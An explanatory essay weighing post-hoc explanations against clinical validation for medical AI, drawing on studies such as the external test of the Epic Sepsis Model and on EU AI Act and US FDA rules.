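In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding". Users feel that they understand the system, but they have learned only about a second, simpler model that imitates it. Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a very different explanation. These explanations don't help much in working out who was responsible for an error, because an investigator would have only an approximate account of the decision and might need a separate one for each opaque part of the system.

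Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices. They also suggest letting users vary the inputs and see how the output changes. When a baby may be born too early to survive, doctors and expectant parents can already use decision aids this way to see how the uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation.

### Reliability as a reason for trust

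In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a good record can justify believing a system whose workings nobody can follow. They first point to a problem with explanations, which is that the program that explains an opaque system is usually opaque too. A user who won't trust the system without an explanation therefore has no better reason to trust the program explaining it, and at some point she has to accept a process because it works.

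They list four kinds of evidence that a process works:

- Its results match known solutions and experimental data.
- Its results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model.
- It has a record of successful use.
- Experts in the field have examined and approved it.

Durán and Jongsma think a doctor must still decide how to act on a reliable result. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Giving antibiotics at once will expose some babies to side effects for no benefit, while waiting for symptoms may let a dangerous infection develop. Two doctors who believe the result and put safety first can make different choices.

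Véliz and colleagues object that a reliable system can become unreliable without anyone noticing. They imagine one that has learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory later closes, the system may overrate the severity of their cancers, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The error is hard to see because a patient who recovers from needless surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal it.

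This is a good reason not to treat past performance as permanent proof. But it is about how to establish that a system is reliable, and doesn't settle whether reliability is enough. An explanation showing that the patient's address was raising the score might have helped, but only if the person reading it knew that the factory had closed.

### The case for explanations, claim by claim

Some writers hold that patients can't properly consent to treatment if nobody can tell them how an AI system reached their diagnosis. Blackman and Veerapen reply that consent depends on knowing the risks and benefits of a treatment, and has never required knowing how it works. They cite estimates that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Doctors also reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. Few people would say that patients in these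 cases can't consent to treatment.

The reply is convincing for diagnoses but less so for recommended treatments. Véliz and colleagues point out that a system recommending a course of chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. A patient who would disagree with those assumptions needs to know about them. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such systems should offer several suitable treatments and describe their risks and side effects. If the developer also disclosed what the system's ranking of treatments was designed to achieve, the patient could choose by her own values without knowing how the system calculated the ranking.

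Clinicians also have a duty to justify their decisions, sometimes in court. A doctor may find it hard to defend herself if she follows an unexplained recommendation and harms a patient, or if she rejects good advice. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the legal test is whether she acted reasonably on all the information she had, and the system's output is only part of that. They compare AI to clinical guidelines, which doctors use without having to obey them, although about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison is imperfect because the experts can usually explain their recommendations, and a doctor may see that the reason doesn't apply to her patient.

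*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions, and can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. Experiments on clinicians give little support to the claim about accuracy, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model. The claim about justification is more plausible, but a justification based on an inaccurate explanation may only make a bad decision easier to defend.

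A third argument is that patients need reasons to challenge a decision. Blackman and Veerapen accept this as an objection to opaque systems that act alone, but not when a clinician makes the final decision, because the patient can ask her for her reasons. However, this assumes that the clinician has reasons of her own. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. A doctor misled in this way may sincerely defend the system's mistake when a patient questions her.

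The demand for reasons is strongest when patients compete for treatment. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that allocates scarce dialysis machines by predicting kidney damage. They would use a model simple enough for people to follow, with rules fixed in advance, even if it were somewhat less accurate. Post-hoc explanations of a complex model would not be enough, because patients need to know that the same rules apply to everyone.

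Explanations can also reveal that a model is right for the wrong reasons. One well-known model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needs that care. He concludes that a model should be tested for the exact decision it will inform.

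London is right about the lesson, but someone has to notice that the first test was the wrong one. The model could have scored well on past patients because their records contained the same pattern. Anyone who saw that asthma lowered the model's risk estimate would have asked why. This is a strong reason for developers and auditors to inspect models before hospitals use them, but a weaker reason to show explanations to a doctor treating one patient.

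Cinà and colleagues similarly call the choice between explanation and evaluation a false one. Developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before starting a slow, expensive trial. Cinà and colleagues answer seven criticisms of explainable AI but concede a good deal to most of them, including that explanations are no substitute for rigorous testing.

The last dispute is about whether requiring explainability reduces performance. Blackman and Veerapen argue that the requirement can never improve the best achievable performance, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models and the best of them can at most equal the best overall. This is true, but the loss may be zero, and Rudin argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful variables. Blackman and Veerapen's argument also doesn't apply to adding a post-hoc explanation,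 which leaves the model unchanged. It would apply if regulators refused to approve any model too complex to explain well, which is the rule that Babic and colleagues fear.

### When a claim of accuracy fails

Relying on proven accuracy instead of explanations requires good proof. A developer's figures can differ greatly from a hospital's results, as they did for the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system from a large US supplier of electronic health records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

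The developer had reported that the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis. It raised alarms in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

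Explaining each alarm would probably not have exposed the problem. A fast pulse is a sensible reason to suspect sepsis, and doctors could have seen it given as the reason for both true and false alarms. Wong and colleagues found the failure by checking what happened to the patients.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, write that a convincing case for a diagnostic system requires more than high accuracy on past records. It also requires independent tests on new patients in other places, separate results for different groups of patients, studies of the system's effect on care, and monitoring once it is in use.

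Local testing matters because equipment and patients differ from place to place. Blackman and Veerapen cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development. But at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade.

Results by patient group matter because a high average can hide poor accuracy in one group. Suppose a system is right for 828 of 900 patients from one group (92%) and 72 of 100 from another (72%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, which is a poor guide for patients in the second group. With only 100 patients tested, the true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 80%. Developers therefore need to test enough people from smaller groups, not just report the results they already have.

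Monitoring could reveal changes like the closure of the imagined factory, if somebody records how patients fare. When treatment makes it impossible to tell whether the system was right, as with needless surgery, a hospital would need a trial. It might introduce the system on randomly chosen wards and compare deaths and complications there with those on the other wards. The trial would also show whether accurate warnings affect patients' outcomes, since staff may ignore them or already know about the problem.

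Trials also have limits. Cinà and colleagues note that trial participants are often unlike ordinary patients and that the results go out of date. Outdated results are a particular problem for software, because a developer may update a system before the trial of the old version ends. Requiring a full trial for every small update would be unreasonable, but a hospital can rerun a test on its own recent patients fairly cheaply.

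Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem if it makes a model less likely to work in new settings or worsens the decisions that clinicians and machines make together. Researchers can test for both effects.

### When the system is right more often than the doctor

Asking a clinician to check every output makes sense only if she can recognise mistakes. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

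Suppose the system's mistakes and the physician's are unrelated. In 100 of the very hard cases, the system would be right and the physician wrong in about 53, and the physician would be right and the system wrong in about 6. A physician who reviewed the system's answers and corrected half of those 6 mistakes would add 3 right diagnoses. But if she also overruled more than 3 of the 53 right answers, or about 6% of them, she would lose more right diagnoses than she added. For the emergency cases, the limit would be about 11%.

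Doctors may find it hard to be so selective. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors who disagreed with a correct answer from the AI rejected it at least 40% of the time.

The comparison probably makes the gap look larger than it would be in a real hospital. A generalist with a very hard case would normally consult a specialist, and a simulated case has no patient to examine. Some cases are also hard for everyone, so the physician's mistakes and the system's are probably correlated. If she tends to be wrong on the same cases as the system, she can correct even fewer of its mistakes.

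An explanation can still help a doctor who is right less often than the system, if it contains something she can check. The system's diagnosis may depend on a drug that the patient stopped taking last month, and she can correct the record without being the better diagnostician. She may also know something that is missing from the system's data, such as the recent seizure that raised the lactate in the hypothetical sepsis patient. Or the explanation may name a test that would confirm the diagnosis or rule it out, so that no one has to take her judgment or the system's on trust.

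The doctor is much less able to judge whether the findings support the diagnosis, because the system is better than she is at that task. A fluent argument for one of its 17 wrong answers could easily persuade her. The hospital would learn more about how often such arguments are wrong by following up its patients than by asking doctors how convincing the arguments seem.

### What the rules require

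The main rules in Europe and the United States require different things, and only some of them concern explanations:

| Rule | Explanation | Disclosure | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Information that helps explain outputs, where applicable | Yes, in instructions for users | Developers must state tested accuracy |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No general duty | No |
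| US exemption for decision-support software | Yes, enough for a professional to review the basis of a recommendation | Recommended in official guidance | No official review before sale |
| US rule on certified health records | No | Yes, about predictive tools | Disclosure of test results, with no minimum accuracy |

Article 13 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. This is mostly a duty to disclose, and a developer could meet much of it without explaining each diagnosis.

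Article 13 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the timetable. According to the law firm CMS, the obligations for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 comes closer to a right to an explanation. It lets people ask what part an AI system played in an organisation's decision and what the main elements of that decision were. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must believe it has harmed their health, safety or rights. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency triage and decisions about who qualifies for public healthcare, but not ordinary diagnostic devices. If an AI system misread a patient's scan, the patient would therefore usually have no claim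 under Article 86.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date, because the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't give it a separate date. However, the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear how much patients can use Article 86 before then.

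Under US law, by contrast, explanation can help software avoid regulation as a medical device. To qualify, a tool must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. It must also meet other conditions, one of which excludes software that analyses medical images. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends giving users a plain-language account of a tool's purpose, data, logic and testing.

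A tool that fails this test can still reach the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device. The exemption in effect lets a doctor's review replace the agency's. The experiments on clinicians suggest that a doctor's review is a poor substitute, because doctors who can read the reasons for wrong advice often accept it anyway. But the FDA's review is not always demanding. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that manufacturers had brought most AI devices to the US market by showing that the devices were substantially equivalent to existing ones, usually without clinical trials.

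Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers of certified electronic health records to disclose 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supply, including the training data, any tests at other sites and measures of fairness. This would help a hospital decide whether a sepsis model suits its patients, but the rule sets no standard the model has to meet. In December 2025, the federal office responsible for health information technology proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers.
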